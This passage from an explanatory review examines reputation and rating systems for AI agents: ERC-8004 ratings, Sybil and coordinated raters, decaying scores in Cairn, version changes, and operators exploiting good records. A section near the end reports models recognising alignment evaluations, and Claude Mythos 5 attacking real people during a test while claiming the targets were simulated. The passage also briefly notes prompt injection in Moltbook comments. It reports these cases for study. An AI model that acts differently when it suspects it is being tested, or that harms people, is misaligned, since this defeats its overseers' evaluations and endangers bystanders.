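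Coordinated ratings sometimes lowered an agent's average. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the ratings flagged as coordinated lowered the median agent's average by 11 points on Ethereum, raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and hardly changed it on Base. Some of the groups may be automated monitoring services that use several addresses. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as the share of raters with a common funder, which is probably higher than the share who were dishonest.

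### Publishing ratings without scoring them

In the earlier draft, the standard's designers described their contribution as making ratings public in a common format, and they expected other organisations to build reputation systems from those ratings. They never presented the plain average as a trustworthy score. The current contract calculates an average only if the person asking supplies a list of raters to include. If a company lists ten clients it already trusts, the average it gets would leave out a stranger's rating of −155,000.

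This is a good defense against the attack, but only for someone who has such a list. A company new to the market may not know any of the raters, and it is the kind of user that most needs a public registry. Xiong and colleagues add that the services meant to judge raters don't exist yet, and that outside scorers have to work from the same unreliable ratings.

Outside scorers could extend trust from a few known raters, as TrustRank does with websites, or run their own tests. The service Helixa already ignores the average rating and calculates its own score from 0 to 100 for agents on Base. But a scorer that accepted only ratings with some evidence of an interaction would be left with about 800 of the nearly 123,000 ratings on Base.

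Xiong and colleagues recommend several changes to the standard:

- Each tag should have a fixed unit and range, and one tag should serve as the overall rating.
- The default summary should use a median or a trimmed mean, and should limit how much each rater can contribute. One rater on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.
- Each rating should refer to a payment or a completed task that the contract can verify.
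- The cost of a rating should rise with its influence. For example, raters could put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating.
- The standard should include a basic Sybil filter, with a cap on the influence of raters who share a funder.

A median would protect the agent with 1,552 ratings from a single extreme rating. It would do much less for an agent with four honest ratings, because five false ratings would control the median and cost less than two cents on Base. The cap on raters with a common funder would also penalise honest customers of the same exchange unless the filter could recognise exchanges.

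Requiring proof of payment would be a bigger improvement, since it would exclude people who had never dealt with the agent. But as with Ramji and colleagues' payment-based scores, an operator could pay its own agent and get most of the money back. If a marketplace took 5% of each payment, faking $100 of business would cost $5. Weighting ratings by the amount paid would make large frauds more expensive, but it would also give the largest customers the most influence.

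Requiring proof would also exclude users of free agents, and the proof might identify the wrong customer. Later in the *ERC-8004* thread, one developer explained that a regulated custodian, a firm that holds money for others, may sign a company's payments. Ratings that rely on those payments then appear under the custodian's address, and the company loses its history if it changes custodian. Another participant described AgentBond, in which agents set aside their own money before accepting work and forfeit it to the client if they fail. AgentBond therefore doesn't depend on opinions alone, but someone still has to decide whether the agent failed.

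### When the file, the model or the owner changes

ERC-8004 attaches ratings to an agent's number, and they stay there whatever happens to the agent. If the owner changes the link to the registration file, the blockchain records the date. But 27% of registrations on Base link to an ordinary web page, which the owner can edit without changing the link.

A change of model may go unrecorded, because the agent's registration file doesn't have to name the model. Chain.Love suggests that raters include the model and version in the optional file attached to each rating. That would let a scorer separate the ratings by version, but most customers can only report the model and version that the operator tells them.

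An agent's owner can also change. In the current standard, each identity is an NFT, a unique digital token that people can trade. After a sale, the contract clears the address that receives the agent's payments, so the buyer has to set a new one, but the ratings remain. Suppose someone buys the agent with 1,552 ratings and replaces its model with a cheap one whose ratings average 70. After 100 new ratings, the overall average would still be 98.1.

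One participant in the forum thread doubted that an agent's rating would mean much after the agent was sold. A trading agent that made 200% for its first owner might lose money for the next because the market had changed, and even the same model gives different answers to the same request. A success rate can be useful despite random variation, because it doesn't have to predict each result. The changed market is a more serious objection because the agent earned its rating under different conditions, and a sale can also change the operator, the model and the customers at the same time.

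There are legitimate reasons to allow transfers. A business may sell an agent together with the staff and software behind it, and an owner who hopes to sell has a reason to protect the agent's record. Some companies also register agents in bulk and then hand them over. An account associated with the Nookplot project, for example, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. A rule that reset ratings after every transfer would treat these handovers like sales.

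A seller could also easily avoid such a rule by giving the buyer the secret key to the owner's address, since the registry would then show no transfer. *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026) proposes letting a separate token control an ERC-8004 identity. Selling that token could change who controls the agent without transferring the identity, so a scorer would have to watch both the token and the identity.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a permanent identity that links an agent's accounts on different blockchains. If the owner unlinked an account, penalties the agent had earned there would stay with the identity, but good ratings would no longer count. This would make it harder to escape a bad record by unlinking an account, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had replaced the model.

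Nobody can guarantee that the same agent remains behind an ERC-8004 account, so *ERC-8273* (Li, Zha and colleagues, 2025) proposes certifying individual actions instead. A certifier would examine the agent and then approve an action, such as a currency trade. The approval would expire when that blockchain transaction ended, so a new owner could not inherit it. The proposal does not specify which certifiers to trust or how they should examine an agent. It also covers only actions on a blockchain, so it would not help a company choose an agent to read invoices.

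## Cairn: ratings that expire

In Cairn, a rating service that Chard and colleagues described in September 2026, a rating loses half its weight every three days. A plain average of ERC-8004 ratings weights old and new ratings equally. An agent asks Cairn for the community's opinion of a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and submits a rating with a written reason afterwards. Cairn gives each item it rates one standard identity so that ratings from different agents can be combined.

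Decay doesn't depend on version labels. If an operator secretly replaces the model inside an agent, new results gradually outweigh the old ones, even if nobody knows why the results changed. Other memory systems for agents delete a stored fact when a new one contradicts it. Cairn uses continuous decay instead because a service can get worse without contradicting any stored fact.

Agents can also find a service that suits a task by searching the written reasons, but this search works least well for services with mostly bad reports, where a warning matters most. For these, the right service appeared among the first five results 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Reports of failure resemble a description of the task less closely than reports of success do. The designers therefore warn against treating a service's absence from the results as a sign that it is safe.

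### From ratings to a score

Cairn's scoring descends from a method that Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for online trade. The beta distribution describes how plausible each possible success rate is, given the results so far. If *g* is the amount of good evidence and *b* the amount of bad, the distribution's average is

*m* = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

This is the estimate used earlier for the two invoice agents. A rating can also be partly good. For example, a rating of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 adds 0.7 to *g* and 0.3 to *b*.

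Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor, which multiplies all old evidence by a fixed number whenever a new rating arrives. They tried it on an agent that receives 25 good ratings followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the estimate rises to 96% and then falls to only 50%. With a factor of 0.9, it rises to 91%, drops below 50% after the seventh bad rating, and ends at 14%.

Under that rule, an agent that nobody hires for a year keeps its score. Cairn's ratings lose weight over time, so an agent has to keep earning a good score. The weights follow the same formula as in AgentRank-UC, and *g* and *b* are sums of the weighted ratings.

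Cairn then pulls the estimate towards 0.5 when there is little evidence. If *n* = *g* + *b* is the total weight of the evidence, the following rule matches the figures that Cairn's designers give:

score = 0.5 + [*n* / (*n* + 3)] × (*m* − 0.5).

A new entity starts at 0.5. If its first rating is the worst possible, *m* falls to 1/3, but because the fraction in brackets is 1/4, the score falls only to 0.458. If all their ratings were new, Agent A would score 0.82 for its ten perfect jobs, and Agent B would score 0.94 for its 940 successes in 1,000 jobs.

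These formulas assume the rater knows which service deserves the credit or blame. An agent that used five tools on a failed job may not know which one caused the failure. *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback* (Klos and La Poutré, 2004) extended the Beta system to this situation. In its simulations, agents asked one another for information and then learned only what share of their combined answer was right. If that share was 60%, each source whose information the agent had used received 0.6 of a good rating and 0.4 of a bad one. Sources that had given a different answer received the reverse. Over many jobs with different combinations of sources, the ratings tracked the agents' real abilities.

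### Choosing the half-life

Suppose an agent receives ten ratings a day and its success rate suddenly falls from 90% to 50%. Ignoring the prior and the pull towards 0.5, its expected score *t* days later is

50% + 40% × 2^(−*t*/*H*),

where *H* is the half-life. After one half-life the score is 70%, halfway between the old rate and the new one. That takes 3 days with Cairn's half-life and 30 days with one ten times as long.

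The longer half-life makes the score steadier before the fall. If the success rate is *p* and *k* ratings arrive each day, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is approximately

√[*p*(1 − *p*) × ln 2 / (2*kH*)].

At a 90% success rate, this is about 3.2 percentage points with the 3-day half-life and 1.0 with the 30-day one.

| | 3-day half-life | 30-day half-life |
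|---|---|---|
| Standard error before the fall | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Score just before the fall | 90% | 90% |
| 3 days after | 70% | 87% |
| 9 days after | 55% | 82% |
| 30 days after | 50% | 70% |
| 90 days after | 50% | 55% |

The best half-life depends on how the agent changes. If its success rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a day, old ratings make the score too high by about 0.4 points with the 3-day half-life and 4.3 points with the 30-day one. Taking into account both this error and random variation in the ratings, the best half-life is about 9 days. If the success rate falls by half a point a day, the best half-life is about 3 days.

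When an agent's updates are rare and sudden, all ratings since the last update are equally relevant, and earlier ones may be worthless. No half-life weights ratings this way. Two months after an update, the agent has 600 relevant ratings, but a 9-day half-life gives a score only as precise as a plain average of about 260. If the next update cuts the success rate from 90% to 50%, the score takes 27 days to come within five percentage points of the new rate. A shorter half-life would respond sooner but give even less weight to relevant ratings from earlier in the months between updates. A full reset would suit this agent better, as long as somebody knew when the update happened.

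*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) uses a mathematical model of an agent that switches between hidden states, each with its own success rate. In its four-state example, decay did not help with an agent that never changed. It also did not help with one that was more likely to switch states between jobs than to stay in the same state, because that agent's recent results revealed little about the next one. Decay was useful for agents that changed occasionally, but when changes were very rare, the error depended heavily on the exact decay rate. An AI agent that gets a new model every few hundred jobs falls into this last group. ElSalamouny and colleagues found no method in existing research for choosing the rate.

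They also showed that decay limits how certain a score can be. With Jøsang and Ismail's factor of 0.9, the total weight of the evidence never exceeds that of ten new ratings. In Cairn, the limit depends on how often an agent is rated. An agent that gets ten ratings a day has evidence equal in weight to about 43 new ratings, while an agent that gets one a day has about 4.

This puts rarely used services at a disadvantage. By the formula above, a tool that always succeeds but receives one rating a day has an average score of about 0.70, while a tool that succeeds 75% of the time and receives ten a day scores 0.72. With a 30-day half-life, the first would score 0.95 and the second 0.75. A short half-life therefore brings back some of the bias towards popular services that an estimate of quality should avoid.

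### Letting the evidence set the window

A rating system could instead choose how far back to look separately for each agent. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) proposes using the longest stretch of recent history that shows no sign of a harmful change. The method compares each possible stretch with all the shorter, more recent ones inside it. It rejects the longer stretch if the estimate from it fits the results in a shorter one much worse than the best estimate from that shorter stretch alone.

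Suppose the agent has succeeded 90% of the time for 60 days and then 50% of the time for the next three. Its average over all 63 days is 88%, but only about 15 of its last 30 jobs succeeded. This gap is far too large to be chance, so the method would discard most of the older ratings and estimate a success rate close to 50%. With Cairn's half-life, the score would still be around 70%. If the agent hadn't changed, the method could have kept the ratings from all 63 days.

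The estimate would be rough at first, with a standard error of about nine points from 30 jobs. Someone also has to decide how large a gap counts as a change, and a small or gradual change could go unnoticed for weeks. Fixed windows have a similar weakness. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a review of methods for detecting changes in data, explains that large windows may miss rapid changes and small ones may miss gradual changes. An attacker in an open rating system could also submit a burst of false ratings that looks like a real change, causing the method to discard the honest record.

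### Liars, colluders and agents that turn

Cairn's designers simulated raters who lied, slandered good services or colluded, as well as agents that behaved well until they had a good reputation and then began behaving badly. The scores collapsed once honest raters lost their majority.

For example, suppose a good tool succeeds 90% of the time, a bad one succeeds 10% of the time, and dishonest raters report the opposite of what happened. If 40% of ratings are dishonest, the good tool averages 58% and the bad one 42%, so the good tool still ranks higher. If half are dishonest, the tools tie, and if more than half are, the bad tool ranks higher.

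The pull towards 0.5 limits the damage from a single false rating, whereas in ERC-8004 one extreme number could reduce an agent's average to zero. The pull offers little protection against many false ratings, and the designers acknowledge that Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat.

Decay lets an attacker start such an attack with fewer false ratings. A tool that succeeds 90% of the time and receives ten ratings a day has a score of about 0.86, and 35 false ratings of zero would bring it down to 0.5. If Cairn counted a full year of ratings equally, the attacker would need about 2,900. But false ratings decay too, and nine days after the attack the score would be back to 0.79, so the attacker would have to keep submitting them to hold it down.

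Jøsang and Ismail's original design included another defence, which gave more weight to feedback from agents with good reputations. This could help an honest minority if its members already had better records than the attackers. Klos and La Poutré left this defence out because an agent that does its own work well isn't necessarily a reliable judge of others. An attacker could also earn a good record and then use it to slander competitors.

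A short half-life helps more against agents that were reliable and then start failing. Suppose an agent does ten jobs a day with a 90% success rate, then starts failing every job. With the short half-life, its score drops below 0.5 after about 25 failures. With a 30-day half-life, this would take about 250.

But the agent can also wait for its bad ratings to expire. Suppose it fails so consistently that its score falls to 0.05, then does no work for 18 days. Its score rises to 0.48, higher than a newcomer's after a single bad rating. This lets the operator whitewash the record without changing the agent's name. A buyer who wants to know about rare but serious misconduct, such as deleting files without permission, would need a separate record that fades more slowly.

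The designers also tested how well Cairn detected changes in behaviour under different ways of assigning work. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes that Cairn finds. A score of 1 means it found every change and raised no false alarms.

| How the simulation assigned work | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| More often to entities with higher scores | 0.94 |
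| Only to entities that passed a strict filter | 0.07 |

If every alarm under the strict filter was correct, an F1 of 0.07 means the system found only about 4% of the changes. The filter creates an extreme exposure loop because an excluded entity gets no new ratings. Favouring high scorers without excluding the rest kept enough exploration to detect most changes, and presumably served users better than random choice did.

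The perfect result with random assignment suggests that the simulated changes were large or the ratings plentiful. Real changes may be harder to detect. At ten ratings a day, Cairn's half-life makes a score about as precise as a plain average of 87 ratings. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% requires 1,090 trials at each date, so a change of that size would usually be indistinguishable from random variation.

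### Five thousand agents on Moltbook

The designers also tried Cairn on real agents from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta bought in March 2026. Agents there post, comment and vote, and each has a karma score meant to reflect how others have received its contributions. The team had an AI model, Gemma-4-31B, use a rubric to rate about three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters, 14,966 comments in all.

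Of the 5,000 agents, 73% had an average above 0.65 and 10% had one below 0.35. These averages had almost no correlation with karma (0.02) or upvotes (0.03). Median karma was 117 among agents below 0.35 and 116 among those at 0.65 or more.

Low-scoring agents were mostly careless, not malicious. On average they did fairly well on good faith (0.73) and staying on topic (0.61), but their reasoning scored only 0.23. The judge most often flagged low effort and self-promotion. It also flagged 18 attempts at prompt injection, in which an agent hides instructions in a comment to manipulate other AI models that read it.

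The designers conclude that karma measures popularity and reveals almost nothing about trustworthiness. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026), a study of 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments on Moltbook, suggests that karma may not measure much at all. It found that 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, and that the agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had published only four posts. Agents followed a checklist that they downloaded every half hour, and largely ignored general advice to upvote good posts. Because karma is such a weak signal, outperforming it is not strong evidence for Cairn.

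Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers in a sample of 3,050 posts and their comments. They interpret this as a sign of trust. But agents may follow others simply because they see them often, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001) in a much larger dataset. Neither study shows that agents with more karma do better work.

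To check the ratings, Cairn's designers had a second AI model, Claude Sonnet, rate 3,306 of the comments again. The two models' scores had a correlation of 0.85. The scores were closest for very good and very bad comments, and differed by an average of 0.23 near the middle of the scale.

That is good evidence of consistency, but two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine AI models questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that all nine gave about as much information as two independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. If the two Moltbook judges' errors were as correlated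 as those models' errors, the pair would give about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

Scoring against a rubric, which is closer to what Cairn does, has the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared AI judges on seven collections of essays, conversations and answers that people had rated on graded scales. In all seven, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. Errors in the human ratings could explain part of this gap.

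Comparing the judges with people would help, but the result would depend on which people. Diya Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one AI judge with two groups that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Both groups' combined ratings were reliable, so the crowdworkers were not simply answering at random. The Moltbook judge and the voters may likewise have been applying different standards. A better test would be whether agents with higher scores later do better on tasks that someone can mark right or wrong.

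Three comments are also too few to measure any one agent well. Suppose an agent's comment scores typically vary by 0.25 around their long-run average. The average of three scores then has a standard error of 0.14, and for an agent with a long-run average of 0.5, it would fall below 0.35 or above 0.65 about 30% of the time. Some of the apparent gap between good and bad agents could therefore be due to chance.

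The comments might not even come from the same agent. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, a security flaw that has since been fixed let anyone impersonate any agent on the site.

The finding about karma is more robust because it uses data from all 5,000 agents. Even if chance accounted for three-quarters of the variation in their averages, correcting for it would raise the correlation only from 0.02 to 0.04.

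Cairn's scoring rule does account for how little evidence three reviews provide. It counted each of these reviews as half a rating, so three perfect ones would raise an agent's score only to 0.57, and three of the lowest possible would lower it only to 0.43. After a week without new ratings, those scores would be 0.51 and 0.49.

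## What a record says about a new version or a new task

Cairn discounts every rating by its age, whether or not the agent has changed. A rating system can also discount the old version's ratings when an operator announces a new version. Apple only lets developers keep all their old ratings or discard them all, but a system could instead give old ratings partial weight.

Suppose the old version of an agent succeeded in 90 of 100 uses, and the new version has succeeded in 10 of its first 20. The prior is again one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Statisticians call this a uniform prior because it treats every success rate as equally likely at the start. If each old use counts as *w* of a new one, the new version's estimated success rate is

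(90*w* + 10 + 1) / (100*w* + 20 + 2).

| Weight of an old use | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (full carry-over) | 101/122 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 20/32 | 0.63 |
| 0% (reset) | 11/22 | 0.50 |

Full carry-over is hard to defend in this case. If the new version still succeeded 90% of the time, the chance of 10 or fewer successes in 20 would be less than one in 100,000. But early results are seldom this clear, and on the day of the update there are none, so a rating service has to decide in advance how much weight to give the old record.

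### Learning the weight from past updates

A service that has recorded many updates can use them to test different weights for combining an old version's record with a new version's first few results. For each past update, it calculates an estimate with each weight and compares it with the success rate that the new version eventually reached. The weight with the smallest average error is the best guess for the next update.

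The answer depends mainly on how much success rates usually move. Suppose an update typically shifts the success rate by *τ*, with rises as likely as falls. If the old version succeeded at a rate of *p* over *n* uses, its record is worth about as much as

*p*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *τ*²]

uses of the new version. With a 90% success rate, 100 old uses and a typical shift of 10 percentage points, this comes to about 8 uses, or a weight of 8%. If the typical shift is only 3 points, the old record is worth 50 uses.

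With 10-point shifts, even a million old uses would count for no more than 9 new ones, because the old uses measure the old version precisely but don't reduce the uncertainty about the update. Weighting every old use by the same fixed percentage therefore works poorly for long records. At a weight of 10%, 10,000 old uses would count as 1,000, and the estimate for the new version in the example would still be 0.89. Capping the total weight of the old record would work better.

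Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested three successive generations of four families of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five sets of 200 questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone. Of the 40 changes, 19 were for the worse. One Gemma model scored 30.3% on a test of social bias and its successor scored 65.0%, while Qwen's score on a truthfulness test fell from 51.3% to 24.7%.

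After allowing for chance, these changes correspond to a typical shift of about 10 points, which would make a 10% weight reasonable for a record of 100 uses. In a simple regression on the published scores, when a model scored 10 points above the average on a test, its successor scored only about 1.3 points above the average. With 40 pairs from four families, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 5 points.

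The result may not apply to other models or to smaller updates. Fan and colleagues compared whole generations of models with at most 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also limited replies to 64 tokens, so some of the changes may reflect answer formatting more than knowledge. They advise testing each materially new release again instead of reusing its predecessor's score.

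A few fresh results can help a great deal when a service combines them with data on other models. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public benchmark scores for 84 models. They predicted the scores of 27 models using only data on models released earlier and a few of each model's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one fresh score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the measure counts the fresh scores as predictions with no error. They still concluded that a small test of the new model adds more than further data on old ones.

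*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) applies the same idea to an agent that keeps its stored memories when its operator replaces the model. The paper used 20 fixed questions to predict accuracy on 140 others. The predictions were off by about 10 percentage points on average, though chance alone would produce much of that error with 20 questions. The paper recommends using the short test to stop an obviously bad upgrade and the full test before approving one.

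*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which all earlier evidence expires when the model changes and the agent has to pass new checks. This rule would lose little if updates usually shift success rates by 10 points and new tests take few resources. It would lose much more after a minor fix. Like any carry-over rule, it depends on someone noticing the change, through disclosure or a method such as fingerprinting.

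### When the totals mislead

A record can also mislead when the version stays the same and the tasks differ. Suppose two agents have each done 100 jobs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy jobs | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard jobs | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| All jobs | 67 of 100 (67%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

A did better on both kinds of job, yet its overall score is 15 points lower because most of its jobs were hard. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If both agents had done equal numbers of easy and hard jobs at these success rates, A would have scored 77.5% and B 70%.

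A market can easily produce this pattern. Customers who know that A is good give it their hardest work, which lowers its score. An operator who cares about the score then has a reason to turn down hard jobs.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the problem is the mix of jobs. The usual statistical tests could even make matters worse, because someone who accepted only statistically significant differences would choose B. The 15-point gap in the totals is unlikely to arise by chance, while A's leads on easy and hard jobs are both small enough to.

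### Separate records for each kind of work

*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. Each entry also records how someone checked the work and how strong that check was. An automated scan counts for less than a test that runs the program, which counts for less than a review by an expert who tries to break it. Recent entries count for more than old ones.

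In one example, a client needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate under automated tests, but only 10 security jobs, which automated scanners checked. Agent β has completed 50 debugging jobs and 30 security jobs, with an 85% success rate on the security jobs under expert review. The reputation system ignores the debugging records and prefers β. It either rejects α or requires a larger deposit, which α would lose if its work proved poor.

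The preference for β is sensible, but *AgentReputation* proposes a design and reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that its cards predict future work better than a single score. Chishti and colleagues also don't say how to calculate how much more an expert review should count than a scan, which they list as an open problem. β's record is also short. With 30 jobs, an observed success rate of 85% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

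Ignoring the debugging records probably wastes information. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks the models had in common. A model that is good at one demanding task is usually good at others, although Chishti and colleagues argue that performance in one field does not indicate performance in another. But the models Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied differ widely in general ability, so debugging scores may be much less informative about two agents built on equally capable models. Their finding also concerns ability, and an able agent may still be careless with a client's files.

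Finer records each contain less evidence. Suppose an agent with an 80% success rate has done 1,000 jobs. The standard error of its overall score is about 1.3 percentage points. If a service divides the jobs evenly among ten types of task, three levels of checking and four versions of the agent, each of the 120 records contains about eight jobs, and the standard error of each score rises to 14 points. Most agents would then have little more evidence than a newcomer in almost every category.

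A service can reduce this problem by using evidence from other agents or tasks. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes a simulated labour market for AI agents that keeps a separate record for each agent and task but starts each one from the community's base rate. For example, if agents typically succeed in 70% of security audits and the service counts this base rate as ten jobs, an agent that succeeds in its first three audits scores (7 + 3)/13, or 77%. Starting from the uniform prior, it would score 80%. The agent's own results in related tasks could provide a better starting point than the community's average. The service could learn how much weight to give them from how well results in one kind of task have predicted results in the other.

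Fixed categories are also a problem because a job may fit several or none. *TrustFlow* (2026) replaces them with a list of numbers that represents the topics in which an agent has earned its reputation. Software converts the text of each job into the same kind of list, so a client can look for agents with a strong record in the topics a new request involves.

### Prompt-to-Leaderboard

The most detailed record would rank models separately for each prompt, but nobody could collect enough votes for that. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a language model to predict the ranking, using up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes on 130 models. The trained model reads a prompt and produces a Bradley-Terry score for each of the ranked models without seeing any of their answers.

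Prompt-to-Leaderboard gives the example of SQL, a language for searching databases. Only 0.6% of prompts on the site concerned SQL, so the site would have to collect around a million votes to get the 3,000 to 5,000 needed for a stable SQL ranking. A narrower subject would require even more votes overall. The paper's method instead uses votes on similar prompts.

It predicted 41,507 votes held out of the training data much better than the ordinary ranking did. Its improvement over the ordinary ranking was several times larger than that ranking's improvement over a coin toss.

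The team also built a router that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. It competed on Chatbot Arena for about a week in January 2025, where its best version scored 1,389 and the best single model available to it scored 1,364. A 25-point lead is modest and means the router would win about 54% of votes between the two. The lead was 51 points when the team compared each competitor's score in its weakest category. The router also beat every model it could choose from on LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objectively correct answers, which suggests that the predictions reflect more than voters' tastes.

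A company can use Prompt-to-Leaderboard to rank models for its own work. In tests on mathematics and Chinese-language prompts, 100 to 250 sample prompts without votes were enough to bring the predicted ranking close to the best that the training data allowed. But the system scores only the models it was trained on, so a new version needs new votes and further training. If voters rarely asked about handwritten Polish invoices, the ranking for that task would also be an extrapolation from other prompts, and the company should check it with some of its own invoices.

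### Tests and real use

A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, even when the task looks the same. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended.

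A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily act differently. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits and had an AI judge look for cases in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. The judge found such cases in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, a buyer can't tell how much to discount the results.

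Discounting tests that a model may have recognized as tests could greatly weaken its record. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without deleting a file it should have kept. If the tests represent ordinary use, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, and a cautious buyer counts only the other 40, the failure rate could be as high as 7%. This is a worst case, because many of the 960 results may still be informative.

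The opposite confusion also occurs. During an AISI test in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

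Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A rating service should therefore give bad test results more weight than good ones when predicting how a model will behave in ordinary use. Ratings from real jobs partly avoid the problem that models may behave differently in tests, but they cover only the failures that customers notice.

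### Building a reputation and then spending it

An operator can also deliberately make future behaviour differ from past behaviour by building a record with a good model and then serving a cheaper one. In Cairn's tests, the researchers scheduled when simulated agents would turn bad, but a real operator would switch models when it was profitable.

Suppose an operator charges 10 cents to read an invoice. A good model costs 6 cents per invoice and satisfies customers 95% of the time, while a cheap one costs 2 cents and satisfies them 70% of the time. Customers leave when the score drops below 90%. The operator handles 100 invoices a day and saves 4 cents on each one by switching to the cheap model.

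| How the service calculates the score | Invoices before the score drops below 90% | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ratings, after 1,000 good-model invoices | 250 | $10 |
| Average of all ratings, after 10,000 good-model invoices | 2,500 | $100 |
| 30-day half-life | About 970 | $39 |
| 3-day half-life | About 97 | $3.90 |

If we ignore interest, the switch pays when

saving per job × jobs before customers leave > profit per job × jobs lost while rebuilding + cost of a new name.

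If a new name is free and the operator loses 500 jobs while rebuilding its record, the right-hand side is 500 × 4 cents, or $20. The switch is then profitable under the 30-day half-life and for the operator with 10,000 old ratings, but not in the other two cases. With full carry-over, a longer good record gives the operator more time to exploit it. A short half-life reduces that time but also lets the operator rebuild a good score sooner, so the right-hand side shrinks too.

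Gatta and colleagues model a more drastic betrayal, in which the agent takes some of the money that clients have entrusted to it. Let *v* be the value of the business it handles in one period, *θ* the share it could steal, *f* its normal fee as a share of *v*, and *s* the share it must deposit and would lose. If *e* is the cost of the honest effort it saves and *k* the cost of re-entering the market, betrayal pays when

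(*θ* − *f* − *s*) × *v* + *e* − *k* > *β* × (value of staying honest − value after betrayal).

Both values on the right are future profits, so *β*, which is less than 1, discounts them. This version leaves out the agent's cost of tying up its deposit.

For example, suppose an agent handles $1,000 a week, earns a 2% fee and could steal half the money. Ignoring effort and discounting, stealing $500 instead of earning the $20 fee gains it $480, or $470 after a $10 re-entry cost. That is more than the $400 in fees it would lose over the 20 weeks needed to rebuild its record, so stealing is profitable. If the agent also had to forfeit a deposit of 10% of the money it handles, the gain would fall to $370 and stealing would no longer be profitable. But deposits also make honest work more expensive, and Gatta and colleagues warn that this can reduce the effort an honest agent puts in.

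In their model, betrayal is also more attractive to an agent that can keep its name and much of its history afterward, because that agent has more future business than one that must start again. This comparison holds the value of each level of reputation fixed, although in a real market that value would change too. An operator that silently serves a cheap model under the old name keeps its record in this way until its ratings reflect the change.

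An operator can take a new name if the old one becomes worthless. Friedman and Resnick modelled a community in which many players meet at random, eventually leave, can change their names and occasionally make honest mistakes. They proved that when names are easy to replace, no stable pattern of behaviour can sustain significantly more cooperation than treating newcomers poorly until they have earned trust. Better-designed conventions therefore can't prevent most of the harm to honest newcomers.

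If updates reset the ratings, a developer can escape a bad record just by changing the version number. A service could prevent this by carrying bad records over in full while discounting good ones, but that would burden developers who really had fixed a bad agent. For example, if the old version succeeded in 30 of 100 jobs and the new one succeeds 90% of the time, the new version would need about 200 jobs to raise the combined score to 0.70.

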